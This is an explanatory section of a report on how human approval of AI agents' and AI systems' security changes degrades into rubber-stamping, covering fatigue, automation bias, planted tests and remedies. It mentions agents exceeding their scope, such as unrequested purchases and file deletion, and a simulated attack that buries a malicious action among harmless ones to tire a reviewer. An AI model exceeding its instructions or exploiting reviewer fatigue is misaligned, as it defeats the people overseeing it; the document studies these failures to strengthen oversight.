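The dates and times here are invented. The company has no sign that anyone has exploited the flaw, so it follows the normal approval process with short deadlines.

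| Change | Takes effect | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Block invoice uploads | 3 March, 14:34 | It reduces the danger while the other reviews continue |
| (c) Issue new credentials | New key installed 3 March, 17:00; old key disabled at 21:00 | Someone may have copied the old key, but disabling it too early would stop three services |
| (a) Patch the preview program | 5 March | The temporary block gives the owner time to reject the first version |
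| (c) Narrow the role's permissions | 17 March, with checks until 17 April | A mistake could stop the quarterly job, and the new key has removed the urgency |

If the logs had shown an attack in progress on 3 March, the on-call engineer would have had to block uploads immediately. The AI system's first rule would have sent every customer to the maintenance page. With a narrow upload block that the two owners had tested and approved months earlier, the engineer could have stopped the attack within a minute and kept the rest of the service running.

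## How approvals become rubber stamps

Approval tiers, records and deadlines all depend on the approver examining the change. A rubber stamp is an approval given with less scrutiny than its record implies. Even diligent, honest approvers can rubber-stamp changes, because they can open every request, spend several minutes on it and feel confident, yet still miss the one thing that matters.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for reviews that become shallow because AI agents act faster than people can check them. They warn that reviews can become shallow long before anything visibly fails. Shallow reviews have several causes, and a company that tackles the wrong one will waste its effort. Hiring more approvers, for example, doesn't help if the requests leave out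 information they need.

Most of the research is about developers who supervise AI coding agents. Hardly any of it observes service owners or platform owners approving security fixes.

### Too many proposals for the time available

Review capacity is the number of proposals that the available approvers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a company has three approvers, each with two hours a day for reviews, and 60 proposals arrive every day. Together the approvers have 360 minutes, or 6 minutes per proposal. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, they can complete only about 14 a day. If the records show 60 approvals in one day, roughly 46 of them can't have had a proper review, however conscientious the approvers are.

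Reviewing all 60 proposals properly would take 25 hours a day, which means 13 approvers instead of three. If half of the proposals need only 5 minutes each, those 30 take 150 minutes. The remaining 210 minutes are enough for eight of the others, which leaves 22 without a proper review. Strict approval takes two people's time for each change, so the three approvers could complete only about seven a day.

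The company can let the queue grow by 46 proposals a day, or the approvers can speed up. Approvers usually get used to spending 6 minutes on each proposal, without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when reviewers also get tired. The simulation uses 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 safe and the other 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score at or above a chosen threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the rest go ahead automatically.

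The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20 per cent. For request number n beyond the capacity, the chance is:

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find how many actions the reviewer should see.

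| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request to the reviewer is worse in every row, because harmless requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer.

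The percentages aren't usable as targets, though. No people took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the result largely follows from the assumption. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in an ordinary queue. It also isn't clear which actions deserved approval, because three AI personas stood in for human reviewers, and one rated 87 actions safe while another rated only 45 safe. The model does show that if extra requests make reviewers less reliable, a company can reach a point where asking for more approvals lets more bad changes through.

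One experiment suggests that the number of requests is not the only cause of rubber-stamping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. Another group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the assistant could always take, could never take or had to ask about. This group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope ones that reached it.

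The second group saw a different selection of requests, and Yan didn't assign everyone at random. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, 60 per cent of the out-of-scope actions went ahead in that group. Perhaps people who had already written a rule felt that they had made the important decision. The experiment shows that people don't automatically scrutinise requests more closely when there are fewer of them. It doesn't refute Turan's model, because eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone.

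### Requests that don't show the effect

A rested approver with plenty of time can still approve blindly if the request doesn't show what the change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents misusing files. Some reports described agents deleting or overwriting files or leaking secrets, and others described weaknesses that could allow this. The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290.

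In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. In 31, a prompt appeared but lacked the information the user needed. At least six reports fall into both groups.

In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. Codex asks permission to run a dense line of chained commands that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for the new word. The user has to work out from the code that this changes "hello" to "replaced" in one file. The prompt also offers to stop asking about that editing command, which can change other files too. Short commands can be just as opaque, since approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever that script contains.

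Because the researchers collected only reports of problems, they can't say how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm. Their examples do show that approvers can pay attention and still lack the information they need. The same can happen with security changes. In the invented invoicing case, a platform owner could have read the first firewall rule carefully without learning that it would cut off the monitoring program.

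Some evidence suggests that people review more carefully when they have something concrete to examine. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Those who inspected changed lines when reviewing code were less likely to approve changes to infrastructure, databases or production settings without close review. The survey can't show whether one habit causes the other, since careful people may do both.

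### Habit

Approval fatigue can set in as requests become familiar. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) worried about permissions at first, but said that "after a while, I feel like, okay, it's asking for similar permissions".

Each uneventful approval also makes reading the patches seem unnecessary. If 3 per cent of patches are faulty, someone who approves 20 without reading them has a 54 per cent chance of approving no faulty ones (0.97^20), and so of saving several hours without seeing any harm.

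The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing code and running commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97 per cent.

These rates don't prove that people are rubber-stamping. If 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. It is more telling that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They clearly will say no to some kinds of request, although plans may also need correcting more often than single commands.

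Anthropic also ran a direct test, in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But roughly 83 per cent approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

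In a 2026 NIST consultation, two other AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, named approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should need a person's approval. All three sell AI agents, which appeal more to customers if they interrupt less, but the test results suggest the concern is genuine.

Many users have gone further and turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything, so they work like pre-approved changes with no set limits.

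Code review shows a slower change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for seven months as they repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source projects. The share of their reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between each reviewer's first and last reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

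The researchers think that habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But justified trust could produce the same pattern. The AI agents received updates during those months, and better code would earn both more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality that could settle the question. A reviewer who approves 37 per cent of changes is also still not approving most of them.

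Knowing about the dangers doesn't reliably stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70 per cent of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and for how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and how carefully they reviewed actions.

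### Automation bias

Unlike fatigue, uncritical trust in a machine's output can affect the first request of the day.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": when a machine takes over routine work, the people left to supervise it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts later studies that found people watch a reliable machine less closely and may follow its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. High reliability can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

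Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of oversight with a coding agent. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers whether they were sure would have revealed very little. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself.

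Participants also seemed to regain trust quickly after a failure. They caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

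The experiment had no group reviewing human-written code. People miss faults in each other's code too, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from trusting a machine. It does resemble a service owner's position in one important way. An AI-written patch usually arrives with a list of passed tests, and the owner has to notice what those tests left out.

### Approving what one couldn't have done

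Some approvers lack the knowledge to judge the change in front of them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gives a frank example. He asked an AI agent to examine a simple personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including missing DNS records that would have made it harder for others to forge emails from his address.

Brockman then told the agent to fix them. Over about an hour, it changed the DNS, encryption and advanced security settings in the control panel of the company that carries the site's traffic. It also moved the site to a different host and began phasing in DMARC, a setting that tells other mail systems what to do with forged messages. Brockman was vaguely familiar with many of the settings, but "wouldn't know offhand the right way to configure them".

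Brockman describes this as a success, and for a personal website it probably was. The agent fixed things the owner would never have got round to. But if a highly technical owner of a simple website can't say what the right settings are, the owner of an ordinary company's service is unlikely to do better. Suppose the invented invoicing service sends its emails through an outside mailing company. A strict DMARC setting could make customers' mail systems reject those invoices unless someone first sets up the mailing company as a legitimate sender. An owner who doesn't know this has no reason to ask about it, and reading the proposal carefully won't help.

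In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who uses AI tools every day is not necessarily a good judge of their output.

Competence can also fade. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Judging a patch for a complicated flaw takes nearly as much understanding as writing one, but if an AI system writes every patch for two years, the service owner may end up approving changes to code that nobody on the team has worked on by hand.

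An approver doesn't always have to understand every detail. A service owner who can't judge a mail setting can still check whether test customers receive their invoices. The approval becomes a rubber stamp when it is recorded as the owner's review of the setting, but nobody who understood the setting reviewed it.

### Rewards for saying yes

Hesitating has immediate consequences for an approver: the deadline passes, the proposal goes to their manager, and if attackers get in meanwhile, the approver is on record as responsible for the delay. Most changes are sound, and approvers often face no consequences for approving a bad one, because some faults never come to light and the approver can blame the AI system for those that do.

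A company still needs deadlines, but if managers receive a weekly list of late decisions and no list of careless ones, approvers will learn to avoid being late. Some approvers also gain directly from saying yes, such as a service owner who has a target for closing security findings, or who persuaded the company to buy the AI system and wants its record to look good.

Schedule pressure can also cause delays, as when an owner puts off a sound patch because of a product launch. In both cases, the decision is based on the schedule rather than the evidence.

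There is little direct evidence on how incentives affect approvals. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked less when they were short of time or the stakes seemed low. One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, "because I just need to get it done". Interviews like these support the idea that deadlines reduce checking, but they don't show how much blame or personal gain affects approvals.

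Rubber-stamping was a problem in identity management long before AI agents. In an access review, a manager receives a list of each team member's permissions and must confirm or remove each one. Many companies do this several times a year because their auditors expect it. Security staff commonly complain that managers confirm every line.

A manager with 12 people who each hold 30 permissions has 360 permissions to check, which takes two hours at 20 seconds each. Many have names like "FIN-RPT-07-RW", so the manager can't tell what they allow. Removing a permission that someone needs brings a complaint the next morning, while leaving one that nobody needs has no visible effect unless an attacker uses it.

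When managers approve everything in an access review without checking, people keep too much access, but programs keep running. If managers approve an AI system's proposals to remove unused permissions without checking, some programs will lose access and stop working.

### How far the evidence applies to security changes

The studies differ in how closely they resemble an owner approving a security fix.

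| Evidence | What people decided on | Main difference from a security approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent, including a dangerous one | Testers had no system of their own to protect |
| Wu and colleagues | Agent actions, including changes to production settings | Developers described their own habits |
| Yu and colleagues | AI-written changes to open-source projects | All kinds of code, with no measure of its quality |
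| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short pieces of AI-written code | Laboratory tasks with no users to harm |
| Zhong and colleagues | File access by AI agents | Only reported problems, so no rate of failure |
| Yan | An assistant's everyday errands | No technical judgement needed |
| Turan | A coding agent's actions | A simulation without people |

High stakes may not be enough to prevent rubber-stamping. The survey included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Owners of live services may well still be more careful than paid testers, who have less to lose.

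Maintainers' reviews improved about a quarter of the merged patches in Patch the Planet, which is also evidence that review of security patches can be more than a formality. But those maintainers knew the code well, and the companies that describe their own patching in most detail give no comparable figure. It is therefore reasonable to expect rubber-stamping wherever the same conditions exist, but not to assume that 86 per cent of approvers would let a dangerous security change through, as Anthropic's testers did.

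### Service owners and platform owners fail differently

A service owner typically receives many small patches, while a platform owner receives a few changes whose effects are hard to see. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 per cent of proposals are faulty, a service owner receives 20 patches a week, and a platform owner receives ten major changes a year. On average, the service owner would receive a faulty patch about every 12 days and the platform owner a faulty change about every three years.

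The service owner's main problems are volume and habit. The patches look alike, most of them are fine, and the owner pays much less attention to the last one on Friday afternoon than to the first one on Monday. But a careless approval usually affects only one service, a staged rollout may catch the fault, and the owner regularly sees what bad patches look like.

The evidence a platform owner needs is in other teams' systems, and reviewing ten changes a year is unlikely to tire them but gives them almost no practice at spotting a bad proposal. They can spend an hour on a request and still rubber-stamp it. In the invented invoicing case, an owner who approved the permission cuts after studying the 60-day log line by line would still have broken the quarterly job. The record would have shown that someone had checked how the services used the role, although nobody had asked the team that ran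 the job.

Someone who reviews patches carefully may still be careless about approving firewall rules and permissions. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference is too small to count as evidence that careful code reviewers are more careful about actions.

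Infrastructure as code makes network and identity changes look like patches, so approvers can more easily mistake them for routine updates. An approver who has accepted 40 routine library updates may review the 41st request in the same few seconds, even if it is a three-line edit that lets a scanning tool read all of the company's storage.

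## Detecting rubber stamps and restoring real review

Careful and careless approvals leave almost the same record. To tell them apart, a manager has to look for patterns across many decisions or test the approvers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect ways of doing both, and argue that supervising AI agents weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. This is a position paper with no new experiments, so the strength of each proposal depends on the earlier research supporting it.

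### What an approval rate can and can't show

A manager cannot judge an owner's approval rate without knowing how many of the proposals are faulty. Suppose an owner approves 98 of 100 proposals. If two of the 100 are faulty, the owner may have caught both, and 98 per cent is the right rate. If ten are faulty, the owner caught at most two and approved at least eight.

Even a 100 per cent approval rate is ambiguous. sysdesign-wiki, a site of notes on software design, cites a review by the UK's financial regulator of about a million changes. Change advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected nothing in 2019. The site concludes that a board that approves everything isn't filtering risk. That is probably true of many boards, but engineers may also fix or withdraw weak proposals because they expect the board to question them. Counting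 the proposals that engineers revised or withdrew before the decision would help to distinguish these cases.

### Other signs of careless approval

| Sign | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent against size of change | Big changes get no more attention than small ones | An open window isn't reading, and experts are faster |
| Questions asked | The approver looked for something missing | A good evidence packet leaves less to ask |
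| Reasons for rejection | The approver finds wrong effects as well as missing paperwork | A few rejections a month are too few to show a pattern |
| Faults found after approval | Real faults got through | Some faults never come to light, and no reviewer could have caught others |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when complicated changes take no longer to review than simple ones. Blast radius is a better measure of a change's size than lines of code, because a three-line edit can open a whole company's storage. It's also fairer to compare owners with their own earlier reviews than with each other, since one may know the code far better.

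They also suggest watching whether an approver disagrees with the AI less often over time. A decline could mean that the approver has stopped checking the changes or that the AI has improved.

All of this is workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and the data could end up in someone's performance review. Goodhart's law also applies: a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An owner who knows the manager counts questions can ask one about every patch. These signs are therefore best used to choose which approvals to re-examine. A second person who knows the system reviews those changes, along with a few the manager picks at random, without seeing the first decisions.

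### How to run a planted test

A planted test puts a deliberately faulty proposal in the queue to see whether the approver catches it, with safeguards to keep it from taking effect. Because the tester knows the proposal should be rejected, the test directly measures whether the approver catches faults, which the other signs only suggest.

1. Choose a fault that has happened, ideally from a proposal that the company once rejected.
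2. Have two people who know the system confirm that an approver could find the fault from the evidence packet.
3. Send the proposal through the usual queue, in the usual format.
4. Make sure that it can't take effect.
5. Tell the approver as soon as they decide, and explain the fault.
6. Record the result and the reason for any miss.

The fourth step needs more than one barrier. The deployment system can block the planted change by its fingerprint, but any edit changes the fingerprint, so the proposal should also sit in a separate copy of the code that nobody can merge or deploy. The tester should try both barriers with a harmless change first. If the test imitates the fix for a real flaw, the real fix must go ahead separately, or the flaw will stay open during the test.

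Airport inspectors face the same danger when they hide a fake bomb in a checked bag. According to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008), if the security officer misses the item, the inspector steps in at once so that nobody loads the bag onto the aircraft. But if the screening equipment was at fault, the inspectors ruled the test invalid and did not record why it failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, recommended documenting all failures. A company should also document every failure, because when an approver misses a fault that the evidence packet hid, the failure shows a problem with the packet.

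### The record in airport screening

Airports also run a computerised version, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

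Some of the catches may have been too easy, because a screener who learns to spot bad image editing will score well without getting any better at finding guns. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34 per cent looked wrongly placed or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags.

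High scores on planted images also don't guarantee success against real attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different kind of test and isn't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason for caution.

Planted tests may improve review as well as measure it, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted ones make them more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the real searches. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts, with feedback, into 250 real searches, students found more of the real Ts and raised no more false alarms.

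In a second experiment with two kinds of target, though, students improved most on the kind the researchers planted most often. If every change a company plants is an overbroad firewall rule, the owners reviewing changes may get better at spotting those and little else.

The choice of test faults therefore matters. GAO's *Aviation Security* criticised one US screening office for choosing its test scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of risk information, so the office could not be sure it was testing for the most likely threats. A company can base its test faults on its own incidents and rejected proposals.

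Results were less encouraging in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which compared one reader who received planted targets with two readers who worked independently, keeping the workload equal. The planted targets didn't clearly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. For an owner, a false alarm means rejecting a sound patch and leaving a flaw open, so a company that plants tests should also check whether its owners start rejecting good proposals.

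### Objections to planted tests

The most serious objection is that the tests damage trust, because approvers may feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. Announcing the programme in advance, reporting results by team and keeping them out of pay decisions helps. Secrecy isn't essential, since Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and still saw their behaviour change. An approver who suspects a test should reject the proposal and say why, as they would with any faulty proposal. During an emergency, however, the same suspicion could delay a real fix, so the tests should stop until it is over.

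The time these tests take is also a fair objection. If a planted change takes two hours to prepare and 25 minutes to review, four a month take nearly ten hours. Several owners can share the same planted change if it concerns a library they all use. The tests are probably worth the time for changes that could cause a long outage or a break-in, but not for routine changes that are easy to undo.

Planted faults may also be unrealistic, as they often are at airports. A patch that a tester wrote by hand may look different from the AI system's patches, and approvers will soon notice. Reusing the AI system's rejected patches avoids this. In the invented invoicing case, the patch that only searched for the text "file:" would make a good test for another service with a similar flaw.

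Finally, the results are useful only if someone collects them. GAO found that US airports had not sent complete threat-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited how the results could be used in training.

### How much a test score proves

Suppose an owner catches 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60 per cent. With so few tests, luck plays a large part. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result, where p is the share caught, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

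(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, this is (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or roughly 39 to 78 per cent. The owner may be missing most faults or catching more than three-quarters of them.

| Planted faults caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

If the same owner catches 15 of the next 20, the new interval is 53 to 89 per cent. It overlaps the old one so much that the improvement could easily be luck. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and about equally hard.

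Combining the catch rate with the approval rate gives an estimate of how many faulty proposals get through. If the owner who rejects 2 per cent of proposals rejects only faulty ones and catches 60 per cent of faults, then about 2 / 0.6 = 3.3 per cent of proposals are faulty, and 1.3 per cent are faulty and get through. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent get through. The estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

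### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen measures and mark the ones they invented. The evidence for six of them varies widely, and none of it comes from owners approving security changes.

| Proposal | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Laboratory searches, with mixed results, and long use at airports |
| Have people record their own view before they see the AI's | Experiments with other kinds of AI advice |
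| Rotate people between tasks | A 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems |
| Separate the approver from whoever benefits | None cited; the case rests on theory |
| Track whether approvers seek more evidence when the stakes rise | None; a new idea in the paper |
| Track whether the AI's writing style changes as approvers tire | None; a new idea in the paper |

**Fewer and better-sorted requests.** The main support for sending approvers fewer requests is still a simulation. Turan also modelled an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire out the reviewer. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack could succeed. But Turan assumed that reviewers would tire, and Yan's experiment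 with people suggested the opposite of the simulation's result. A company that cuts requests should therefore check whether its owners catch more planted faults afterwards.

AWS recommends using automated checks to filter out proposals that break fixed rules, so that people see only the ambiguous ones. This also makes faults rarer in the approver's queue. Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

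Automated checks are usually still worth having. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are faulty and the owner catches 70 per cent of them, so six get through. If automated checks remove 15 of the 20, the owner sees five faulty proposals. Even if the owner's catch rate then drops to 50 per cent, an average of 2.5 get through.

**Requests that state effects.** AWS wants each request to include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. People tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view, so the request should begin with the exact change and its measured effects. For the first invoicing firewall rule, that would have shown immediately that most of the blocked requests weren't uploads. The approver then writes down what they expect to break before reading the AI's reasoning. Approvers may not enjoy this, since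 early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

Minimum review times have a poor record, although they look like a simpler way to slow people down. Becker and colleagues note that people still missed rare targets when they were made to wait before answering.

Rotating approvers reduces fatigue, but a new approver may not know the system, so rotation works best among people who already know the service. Approvers can also rotate between tasks. An engineer who writes one patch a month without AI keeps the skill needed to judge the patches AI proposes.

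Whoever approves a patch should benefit from the decision as little as possible. Approvers shouldn't have a target for the number of findings closed; the security team can have that target instead. Service owners always benefit from keeping their service running, so somebody else should set their deadlines.

### Whether more approvers help

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. These were separate from the outages at AWS, its cloud business. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

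Amazon denies that any such rule exists. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Other reports complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report that temporary rules add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. Amazon could have introduced those rules without requiring a special sign-off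 for AI-assisted work. The public record doesn't establish that the sign-off rule ever took effect, and there are no results to judge it by.

A senior engineer might have recognised the wiki's advice as outdated, but only if the request showed where the advice came from. Correcting the wiki helps everyone who consults it later, and restricting how far a mistake can spread limits the damage even when every reviewer misses it. Amazon says it has fixed the problem and updated its guidance. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...* quotes Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security executive, as saying that relying on human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

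Research on ordinary software changes also gives little support to extra sign-offs. The DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme studies how companies build and release software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slows delivery, and that there is no evidence it reduces failed changes. Slow approval also encourages teams to release bigger batches less often, which makes failures more likely. DORA therefore warns against responding to outages with more approvals and recommends review by colleagues together with automated tests.

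Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that companies that manage change effectively have much better availability, but it found no such association for sending every change to a board.

These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may add boards because they already have outages. DORA's 2019 research also predates AI-written patches. Its explanation still seems sound, because people far from a change may not understand what it will do. That is a reason to avoid routine sign-off by senior managers, but a much weaker reason to avoid asking the archiving owner about a role the archiving service uses.

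A second approver helps more when the two approvers make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 60 of 100 faulty proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 24 of the 40 that the first missed, and only 16 get through. If the second catches only 10 of those 40, then 30 get through, despite twice the work. Evidence from visual searches is mixed. Chen and Howe cite a study in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, while Becker and colleagues cite another in which a second searcher helped. Giving the two approvers different questions to answer should make their mistakes less alike.

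### A monthly check for a service owner

This check suits an owner who approves many patches. In an invented example, the owner of a busy service approved 78 of 80 patches last month and had 20 hours for reviews.

1. Compare the workload with the owner's review capacity. At 25 minutes each, 80 reviews need more than 33 hours, and 20 hours is enough for only 48. The manager already knows that some reviews were too short.
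2. Choose ten approvals: the five fastest among changes with a large blast radius, and five at random.
3. Ask another engineer who knows the service to review them without seeing the first decision.
4. Read the reasons for the two rejections, and list any faults that came to light after approval.
5. Add the month's four planted tests to the running total, which reaches 20 after five months.

The response depends on the cause. If the owner has too little time, the manager should reduce the queue or add a qualified approver before arranging any training. If the owner keeps missing one kind of fault, an automated check for it will probably help more than a reminder to be careful. If the evidence packet left out the effect that mattered, whoever designs the packets should add it.

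### A monthly check for a platform owner

When a platform owner reviews only ten major changes a year, the manager can learn more by examining one recent approval in depth than by running planted tests. At one test a quarter, it would take five years to run 20, which is too long to wait for a catch rate.

1. Ask the owner which services the change could have stopped, and how they found out.
2. Call the owners of two of those services and ask whether anyone consulted them beforehand.
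3. Check that someone tried the way back, and that it would work if the sign-in system were down.
4. Once a quarter, give the owner an old faulty proposal as an open exercise, with a colleague from an affected service in the room.

In a month without a major change, the manager can pick an older approval. The second step reveals the most. In the invented invoicing case, one call to the archiving team would have uncovered the quarterly job that didn't appear in the 60-day log. The exercise gives the platform owner practice at spotting bad proposals, which they rarely get from real ones. Since everyone knows it is an exercise, it can't measure how alert the owner is on an ordinary day.

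If second reviews of one type of patch keep agreeing with approvals the owner made in seconds, the owner may know those patches well. The manager can then consider pre-approving that type within strict limits, which gives the owner more time for other patches. Ten matching reviews are too few to justify this, so the manager should wait until several months of reviews agree.
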